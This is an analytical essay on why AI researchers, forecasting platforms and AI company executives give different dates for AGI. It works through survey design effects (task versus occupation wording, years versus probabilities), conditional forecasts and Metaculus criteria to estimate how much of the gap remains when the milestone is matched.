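# How much of the gap between survey dates and executives' dates for AGI remains when the milestone is the same

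## Three sets of AGI dates and the different things they date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can, though the term has no settled definition. Most predicted dates for its arrival come from three groups. AI researchers answer surveys. Forecasters enter estimates on public platforms and can revise them at any time. Executives, meaning the heads and founders of the companies that build the most capable systems, give dates in essays and interviews. Roughly, researchers' dates fall in the 2040s, forecasters' around 2030 and executives' in the late 2020s.

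Some of that spread is disagreement about how fast AI is moving, but the dates may also refer to different milestones. A researcher may mean the year when machines can do every human task, while an executive means the year when a system can outthink a Nobel laureate. Those two people could hold identical views about the future and still name years far apart.

### The headline dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. Its central milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew 2,778 respondents, gave a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI. The next survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its 50% date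 was 2042, five years earlier, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The same researchers put the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could fully carry out every occupation, at 2098.

Portfolio also describes that sample. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10%), then kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found names. This complicates a comparison with executives, because the researchers most likely to be missing are those who see what the executives see.

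The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

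Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, get most of the attention. One is about a "weakly general" AI system, and the other is about the "first general AI system", a harder milestone. Each has a written list of tests and about 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most recent dated statement that comes directly from an executive. He wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), that if AI's scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer", the world is likely to get what he calls powerful AI. For executives as a group, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats a range from LEAP's first report, which compared its panel with the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

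| Who | When they answered | What they dated | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI: every task | 2047 | AI Impacts |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: every task | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL: every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
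| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling holds | Amodei |
| Company leaders as a group | by late 2025 | "Human-level AI" | 2026–2029 | Wladawsky-Berger |

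The second column matters as much as the fourth, because these answers were given up to three years apart and forecasts have moved a lot in that time. In October 2025 the community median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2033. By July 2026 it was October 2032, and three months later it was November 2030. The median on the weakly general question moved later and then earlier, from May 2027 to August 2028 to September 2027. A gap of two or three years between two rows of the table could therefore be due entirely to when the answers were given.

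Even the newest rows predate November 2026, when ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, before any of this, so their current estimates are unknown.

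### Medians, conditions and "could"

A median date is the date by which a forecaster or group gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The distributions here are wide. On Metaculus, for example, the middle half of the probability for the first general AI system runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A median of "November 2030" is therefore not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that month.

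The groups also calculate their medians differently. AI Impacts asks each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then has to fit a continuous probability curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In the 2023 round, AI Impacts did this with 1,714 answers about HLMI. The combined curve crosses 50% at 2047, which need not be a year that any researcher gave. LEAP's 2050 is the answer of the panelist in the middle. The two methods can yield different years from the same set of opinions, so a difference of a few years between AI Impacts and LEAP is weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

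LEAP's date is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that AGI would exist before 2100, to which the median expert replied 80%, and then asked for the year, supposing that it does. On that supposition experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get plain probabilities one has to multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
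- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That happens in about 2057, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes a straight line between the two points and treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. A news story that compares LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional date from elsewhere therefore makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

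Other dates are conditional too. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which most people would accept. Amodei's date depends on a much bigger condition, that scaling laws continue to hold. These laws are the observed regularities by which AI systems improve as developers use more computing power. Whether they will continue to hold is a large part of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics, so a sceptic could accept Amodei's sentence and still expect powerful AI in 2060.

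Forecasts also differ in whether they say AGI "will" arrive by a date or "could" arrive as early as that date. A statement that AGI *could* arrive as early as 2027 commits the speaker only to some non-trivial chance by then. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A researcher with exactly those views could tell a journalist that machines might outdo people at every task as early as 2027, and tell a surveyor 2047, without contradicting herself. Saying "will" is riskier for the speaker. Elon Musk predicted that an AI *would* be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger, a small site that grades public predictions, marks that prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

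### Where the milestones differ

Seven features account for most of the differences between the definitions.

| Feature | HLMI | LEAP's AGI | Metaculus' first general AI system | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | included | excluded | some robotics | not needed: "geniuses in a datacenter" |
| Unit | tasks | tasks within occupations | a list of tests | fields of knowledge |
| Human comparator | human workers | 90th-percentile professional | set test by test | Nobel laureate |
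| Every or most | every task | at least 90% of tasks in every occupation covered | every test on the list | most relevant fields |
| Cost limit | cheaper than people | at most five times human cost | none | none stated |
| Laboratory or market | feasibility is enough | a product on sale | publicly announced | existence is enough |
| Who judges | nobody | a majority of the panel | Metaculus, by written criteria | the speaker, in effect |

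No column is the hardest to meet on every row. Matching a Nobel laureate is harder than matching a 90th-percentile accountant, but HLMI also covers plumbing and surgery, and a "country of geniuses in a data centre" could exist for years before any machine can do plumbing. A simple correction, such as subtracting five years for the easier definition, therefore won't work.

LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI than AI Impacts' researchers, 2050 against 2042, although LEAP's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost five times as much as a person. On those features LEAP's milestone is the easier one, and one would expect an earlier date. LEAP's experts also answered sixteen months later, with more evidence of rapid progress available. LEAP's milestone is harder in that it requires a product on sale and sets a high human standard for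 comparison, but it is hard to believe that these requirements outweigh the exclusion of all physical work. Differences in who answered and how the question was put probably explain much of the gap.

The wording of a milestone can also change slightly when a report describes it. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up uses the 90th-percentile professional as the comparator, but a footnote sets a different standard, outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that compares surveys, platforms and computing-power models, makes a more consequential error. It says FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, whereas AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A reader of the review would conclude that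 researchers date FAOL so late because businesses are slow to change, but the question was written to exclude that explanation.

Forecasts of when AI could do a job and when it will do it can differ by many years, even when they come from the same person. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. His two dates are therefore about a decade apart, and either could be reported as his date for AGI.

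The difference in who judges, shown in the last row of the table, has already led to one misreported forecast. LEAP often asks panelists what share of the panel will later say that something has happened, because many of its questions can't be settled any other way. In its first report, the Institute presented one such answer as a plain probability, saying that the average expert sees a 23% chance of a rapid-progress world by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger repeats that version. After criticism, recorded in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that the rapid scenario will not happen could still answer 23% if she expects that share of the panel to say it has.

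Under a loose enough definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while the AI Impacts survey of people in the same profession gave 2042. The Cybernews poll is tiny and nearly two years newer, so I would not rely on its exact percentages, but a shift of that size is hard to explain by sampling alone.

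### A careful side-by-side comparison

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has published one of the more careful attempts to line the groups up. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups at the year by which each gives a 25% chance, and prints each group's definition beside its date:

| Group and year of forecast | 25% chance by | Definition, as listed |
|---|---|---|
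| AI company leaders, 2025 | 2026 | unclear |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | all tasks better than humans |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | 2027 | four-part test with robotics |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety forecasting group, 2023 | about 2029 | same as Metaculus |

80,000 Hours discloses the definitions but does not estimate what date the researchers would give for the Metaculus test, or the leaders for "all tasks". It calls the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. It puts some weight on every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that many experts doubt. That is a reasonable approach for a reader deciding whether to take the prospect seriously, but it does not show how much of the spread would remain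 if every group used the same definition.

Three of the five groups in the table used the same definition, yet their dates run from 2027 to 2047. That twenty-year spread is nearly as wide as the twenty-one years for the whole table, so differing definitions explain almost none of it. Those three groups differ in who they are and when they answered. The superforecasters gave their date of 2047 in 2022, before ChatGPT. This answer is only partial because the definitions do not match in the comparison that matters most here, between company leaders and researchers.

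In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the review's author, checked how the groups had done. He found that over the previous eighteen months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results bear on which group to believe, but they don't narrow the gap between the groups, because two groups can be far apart on the same question whichever of them turns out to be right.

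### Three ways to measure what remains

A milestone is matched when two or more groups have given a date or a probability for the same achievement, with the same scope, human comparator and conditions. The remaining gap is the difference between their answers. The question is how much of the distance between researchers and executives in the headline table would remain if everyone dated the same milestone.

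Measured from mid-2028, the late end of Amodei's window, the headline gap is about two years to the date for the harder Metaculus question, 14 to the researchers' HLMI date, 22 to LEAP's and 70 to the FAOL date. Medians exaggerate differences in the far future, however. Suppose one group gives a milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040, and another gives it 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2060. Their medians are 20 years apart, but for anyone planning for 2030 the difference is ten percentage points.

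Comparing probabilities by a fixed date avoids that problem. Metaculus forecasters give roughly even odds that the first general AI system will arrive by the end of 2030. LEAP's experts give about a 20% chance that AGI as LEAP defines it will arrive by 2039, so their probability for 2030 is lower still, and the headline gap is at least 30 percentage points. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed date when it put the same question to Anthropic's staff and to US adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, and converting the 52-point gap into years would require knowing what the doubters expect after 2030.

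The order of the groups is the crudest measure and the least sensitive to how the milestone is defined. If executives still give the earliest dates and researchers the latest on every matched milestone, the groups differ in outlook even where the gap shrinks to a year or two. The order can also change while the headline dates barely move. Superforecasters gave the latest dates in the 80,000 Hours table, fifteen years later than the researchers at the 25% mark. In LEAP's 2026 wave, where both groups answered the same question, the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'.

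## Survey experiments that change only the wording

Researchers and executives are different people answering different questions, so their dates alone don't show which difference is responsible for the gap. AI Impacts has run the closest thing to a controlled test. In each round of its survey, it randomly assigns researchers from one sample to different versions of a question. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference between their dates must come from the question.

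### How the survey works

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, describes its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team writes individually to every author it can reach who has recently published at leading venues. Until 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk, and the team paid respondents $50.

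The 2016 round had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts, the 2022 round had 738, and the 2023 round had 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool does not explain why the dates moved earlier in 2023.

Each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire, and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. Separately, half of the respondents were randomly assigned to give the probability that a milestone would arrive by specified years, and the other half to give the years by which it would have specified probabilities of arriving.

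Either way, each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and her colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to the points. This is a family of curves that climb from 0% towards 100%, and two numbers fix the shape of each curve. The team chooses the two numbers that make the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. Finally it averages everyone's curves, year by year:

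F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives for year t, and n is the number of respondents. The survey's median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2043 and another gives it 10%, the pooled chance is 50%, although both would reject that figure.

### Every task or every occupation

The HLMI and FAOL questions set the same standard, "better and more cheaply than human workers". The main difference is that HLMI applies it to "every task" and FAOL to "all occupations". FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built", not that they already exist. Both questions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

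A consistent person should expect FAOL no later than HLMI. Suppose that from 2047 machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Every occupation, including a surgeon's, consists of tasks, so FAOL would have arrived by then too. It might have arrived earlier, because some human tasks belong to no occupation. A job may require a single system to combine tasks that separate machines do well, and building that system could take a few more years, but it is hard to see why it would take decades.

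The researchers' answers run the other way in every round:

| Round | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds are those of Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio. (Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, the figure AI Impacts first published. Later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

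The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has narrowed since 2022, mainly because researchers now expect both milestones sooner. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the wait for HLMI fell from about 38 years to 18, and the wait for FAOL fell from about 142 years to 74. Researchers still put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI, so their answers to the two questions have not become more consistent.

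Dates for such abstract milestones can also move a long way without any change in wording. A separate team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, including some who had answered in 2016. The combined HLMI date for those who answered both times moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers' views on particular tasks seem much steadier than their views on "every task".

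### Why 69 years overstates the difference

The distance between the two wordings depends heavily on the probability at which one measures it. These are the dates for the 2023 round:

| Chance that it has arrived | HLMI | FAOL | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 |

Grace and her colleagues published the 10% and 50% dates. The other dates come from Adamczewski's reconstruction of their curves. Adamczewski's own figure for the FAOL median is slightly earlier, at 2110.

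The dates from the two wordings are only a decade apart at the 10% mark but 733 years apart at the 80% mark, because the FAOL curve becomes almost flat. Adamczewski found that the individual FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The HLMI answers show no such split. When half of a group is almost certain that something will have happened and the other half is almost certain that it won't have, the pooled curve stays near 50% for a long time, and a few people changing their answers can move the median by decades. This may be why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023.

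Probabilities by a fixed year give a steadier comparison. AI Impacts asked both questions for ten and twenty years ahead, so no curve-fitting is necessary. In the 2023 round, researchers on average gave HLMI an 18% chance by 2033 and FAOL a 6% chance. For 2043, the averages were 35% and 12%. The wording therefore changes the average by 12 percentage points at ten years and about 22 at twenty. This is still a serious inconsistency, since a consistent group would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year, but it is much less startling than the 69-year gap.

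### Asking for a year or for a probability

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, including how they define the milestone. The experiment that varies the form of the answer isolates the effect of wording better, because it keeps the milestone exactly the same.

In the fixed-years version, respondents see several horizons (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each. In the fixed-probabilities version, they see probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and give the number of years until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. A person with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve in both versions.

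In 2023, forecasts from the fixed-years version reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years (2057), while those from the fixed-probabilities version reached it after 17 years (2040). The well-known date of 2047 combines the two. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years version gave later dates in all three rounds up to 2023.

The effect also appears with much more concrete milestones. When the question was about automating the job of retail salesperson, half of the people in the fixed-years version gave it a 50% chance or less by 2043. Adamczewski found that only about 15% of people in the fixed-probabilities version put the 50% point in 2043 or later. A vague definition can't be the main cause, because everyone knows what a retail salesperson does.

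One possible cause is that each version hints at an answer. In the fixed-probabilities version, asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year, and doubters have to enter a very large number. Some evidently did, because the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70 years. Asking instead for the chance within ten years lets doubters enter zero, as at least 15% of respondents did for HLMI.

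In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know whether either version is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. If one version is better, the blended date of 2047 misstates what researchers believe by seven to ten years.

The medians here differed by 17 years, even though the milestone was identical and the respondents came from the same pool. Two groups whose dates for a distant milestone differ by that much may therefore not disagree at all if one gave years and the other gave probabilities. LEAP's experts gave years for set probabilities, so their date of 2050 is most fairly compared with the fixed-probabilities version of the AI Impacts survey. In that comparison, the two groups of experts differ by more than they do in the headline dates.

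### Possible explanations for the occupation gap

Grace and colleagues call the difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts surprising and say they do not know its cause. They argue that if the two terms describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when its wording changes. They also list several ways respondents may have been answering different questions, and the survey's other results make some of these more plausible than others.

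Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a world war or a ban on AI research should give FAOL a later date. But this can't explain much of the gap. FAOL's average probability by 2033 was about a third of HLMI's. For disruption alone to cut it that far, researchers would have to put the chance of a disruption that stops progress within ten years at about two in three. The ratio was about the same for 2043, so they would also have to expect almost no further risk in the following decade, and few people can hold both views.

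Another suggestion is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations and mental work when they think about tasks. AI Impacts' own data count against this as the main explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If they were picturing physical work, we would expect answers such as plumber and nurse. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers may well be flattering their own profession, but they were clearly not thinking only of manual labour.

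The order of the questions is a stronger candidate explanation. Before they dated FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought about the hardest occupation they could name. People who answered the HLMI question did not go through these steps first. It is easy to read "every task" as "tasks in general", but harder to do so right after thinking about which job would be automated last. If this is what happened, the FAOL answers are the more considered ones, and the HLMI dates are too early for what the definition literally requires. The survey can't test this, because everyone who dated FAOL had answered the earlier questions. AI Impacts could test it by giving half of them the FAOL question alone.

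Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and dated the actual disappearance of human jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 round, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect some human somewhere to go on working. He thinks this could account for the whole difference and wishes AI Impacts had asked clarifying questions.

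This explanation fits the split in the answers better than the others do. Adamczewski found roughly two clusters of respondents, one that thinks FAOL is nearly certain by 2100 and another that thinks it nearly impossible. One would expect this if some respondents dated a technical capability and others dated the end of all human employment. The evidence is only circumstantial, since a real disagreement about the limits of AI would produce the same clusters. If the explanation is right, the FAOL date is partly a forecast about law and custom, so one can't use it to show that researchers expect machines to remain incapable until the 2090s.

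In her answers to critics, Grace lists inconsistency between versions of a question first among the survey's serious limitations, and she says the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates".

### Combining both wordings in one curve

Adamczewski instead responds to the inconsistency by pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL, which he treats as two versions of one question because their definitions are so close. More people answered the HLMI question, about tasks, than the FAOL question, about occupations, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give both wordings equal weight. He also replaces the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. For each year, he takes the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the average.

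His combined curve gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual researchers differ widely, with a quarter giving a chance below 1% for 2048 and another quarter a chance above 60%.

The change of curve makes almost no difference to these results, although some of the original fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted gamma distribution turned into 99.98%. Such errors largely disappear across hundreds of respondents, so faulty curve-fitting does not explain the gap between the two wordings. The choice between median and average matters more, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that his choice is the better one, but moderate confidence in pooling the wordings. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the report as an improvement on the earlier analysis.

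Pooling makes sense if the difference between the wordings is noise around one underlying opinion, but less sense if many respondents took FAOL to mean the end of human employment, because 2073 is then an average of dates for two different events. The equal weighting is also arbitrary. AI Impacts happened to write one question about tasks and one about occupations, and a third wording would have produced a different combined date.

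Adamczewski's best argument for a single figure is that people who cite the survey usually report only one of its two dates. He checked 20 publications that cite the 2023 preprint and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The common belief that AI researchers expect AGI in the 2040s therefore depends on which date people chose to cite, since they could have reported the FAOL date from the same sample, which is in the next century.

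### What the experiments imply for executives' dates

The headline gap between Amodei's window and the researchers' HLMI date is 14 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the researchers' date by 56 years in the same 2024 round, and asking for probabilities instead of years moved it by 17 years in 2023. Both effects are larger than the biggest difference Grace and colleagues report between kinds of researcher, which is 11 years. People who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI that much earlier than the rest. On this evidence, a 14-year gap between two medians is not enough to show that two groups disagree about AI.

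Yet none of these wordings brings the researchers' median near the 2020s. The earliest date in the 2023 round was 2040, for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities version. That version is the fairest to compare with an executive's statement, because executives usually name years. If the form of the answer had the same proportional effect in 2024, when the blended wait was 18 years, that version would give about 2037. The gap to mid-2028 would then be about nine years instead of 14. By this rough estimate, the form of the answer could explain about a third of the headline gap.

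Wording can explain less of the gap at near dates. In the 2023 round, the pooled chance of HLMI did not reach 20% until 2031, whereas an executive who thinks powerful AI is likely by mid-2028 is giving it more than a 50% chance by then. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowered the researchers' average probability at ten years by only 12 points, and this moved it further from the executives' estimates.

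Some researchers agreed with the executives. In the fixed-probabilities version, about 15% of respondents in 2023 gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, or by 2030. HLMI includes every kind of physical work, so these respondents were, if anything, more optimistic than Amodei.

AI Impacts has never tested limiting the milestone to work that people can do at a computer, the change of wording that matters most here. Most executives have something like this limit in mind. The forecasts for individual tasks suggest that it might bring the researchers' date forward by less than one would expect. In 2023, researchers expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house. They gave 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal and 27 for solving a famous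 open problem in mathematics. If the hardest tasks on the researchers' list are intellectual, they would still be part of the milestone after the physical tasks were removed.

Replacing "every" with "most" might change the answers more. HLMI and FAOL both require machines to succeed at even the hardest item, while Amodei's powerful AI only has to excel in most relevant fields. A researcher who expects machines to fall short of people in one profession until 2090 could still expect them to outdo people in nearly all the others by 2035, but answers to AI Impacts' two questions wouldn't show that earlier date.

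## Platform questions with written criteria

Metaculus has tried to define AGI in a way that can be checked, whereas nobody could check the AI Impacts survey's milestone of machines being able to do "every task". Each of Metaculus's two main AGI questions has a short list of tests, and forecasters estimate when a single system will first be able to pass them all. Because both questions are on the same platform and draw roughly the same crowd, the gap between their medians gives some idea of how much the criteria affect the date.

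### The two lists

Metaculus opened the easier question in January 2020. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called any system that passed its tests "an artificial general intelligence". The current version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has nearly the same tests but calls a system that passes them "weakly general". Its tasks are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus added the harder question in August 2020 and describes its tasks as completable by "at least some humans".

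| Question | Test | Have AI systems passed it? | Closest survey or executive milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Nobody runs the contest any more | none |
| Easier | 90% on Winograd schemas | yes, by 2022 | none |
| Easier | 75th percentile in SAT maths, from images of the pages | yes, in 2023 | none |
| Easier | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | no well-known demonstration by a general system | AI Impacts' questions about Atari games |
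| Harder | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | no well-known attempt under these rules | none |
| Harder | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot | no well-known demonstration | AI Impacts' question about Lego sets |
| Harder | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average | average yes, by 2024; developers rarely publish every subject | powerful AI, very loosely |
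| Harder | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming test, at the first attempt | developers rarely report it | none |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Both lists also require one unified system, so that a developer can't just bundle a chess program, a chatbot and a robot controller. For example, the system in the easier question should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

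The exam-style tests on the easier list are no longer much of an obstacle. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT maths, above the pass mark of about 600. Metaculus originally also required that the system had seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which would have excluded almost any model trained on the open web, but it has since dropped that condition. The remaining tests take some work to arrange, because somebody has to recruit judges for the Turing test, or connect a general model to an Atari emulator and count its hours of play.

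Only the harder question requires a robot to manipulate physical objects. This makes it slightly closer to HLMI, which includes all physical work, and further from powerful AI, which doesn't need a body. Otherwise, the two questions' criteria have little in common with the milestones researchers and executives are forecasting. HLMI, FAOL and LEAP's AGI all concern paid work, but neither question tests whether a system could hold a job, which was part of 80,000 Hours' complaint about the harder one.

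A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, asked whether Metaculus's harder AGI question is too weak, worrying that a rigid model unable to develop new capabilities for itself could still pass. The price on *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implies a 76% chance that it is. But very few people have traded in this market, and the answer will depend on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

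### Two bars on one platform

The harder question has had the later median throughout:

| Reading | Easier question | Harder question | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

Movements of a few months mean little. Other readings from October 2025 were May 2027 and October 2033. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of the harder question in March 2026 that showed a date of September 2032, almost the same as in July.

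In these readings, swapping one list of criteria for the other moves the median by three to six years. In the October 2026 reading, the easier question reaches 75% at the start of November 2029. Linear interpolation between the harder question's quartiles gives about 40% for the same day, a difference of around 35 percentage points. The easier question has the earlier dates, as expected, whereas researchers' answers about tasks and occupations are not in a sensible order.

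This is weaker evidence than AI Impacts' experiments, because AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random, whereas Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer and when to update their forecasts. The same people may not have answered both questions, or revised both at the same time, even though the two questions have about the same number of forecasters and comments. The number of forecasters has grown by only about a tenth since August 2025, so most of them made their first forecast before then, and some may not have looked at it since.

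The answers to a third Metaculus question, from a different group of forecasters, fit badly with the other two. It asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median of 357 forecasters is 28. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in about January 2030, ten months before the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, but few people would defend that sequence as a forecast. Either the 357 expect faster progress than the 1,900 who dated the harder question, or forecasters expect a superintelligent system to exist before any system meets that question's requirement of getting a robot to build a car.

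The lists also differ in several tests at once, so the medians alone can't show which requirement makes the harder question's date later. My guess is that it's the robot requirement. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, Metaculus forecasters at one point had a median of July 2028 for an AI winning Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which requires passing a demanding Turing test. If conversation were the difficult part of the harder question, that question's median should have been close to July 2028, but it was never earlier than November 2030 in the readings above.

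### Why the easier date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median on the easier question moved 16 months later, although AI systems were improving quickly. The shift could reflect growing doubt about AI progress, but a median also moves later when time passes without the milestone being reached.

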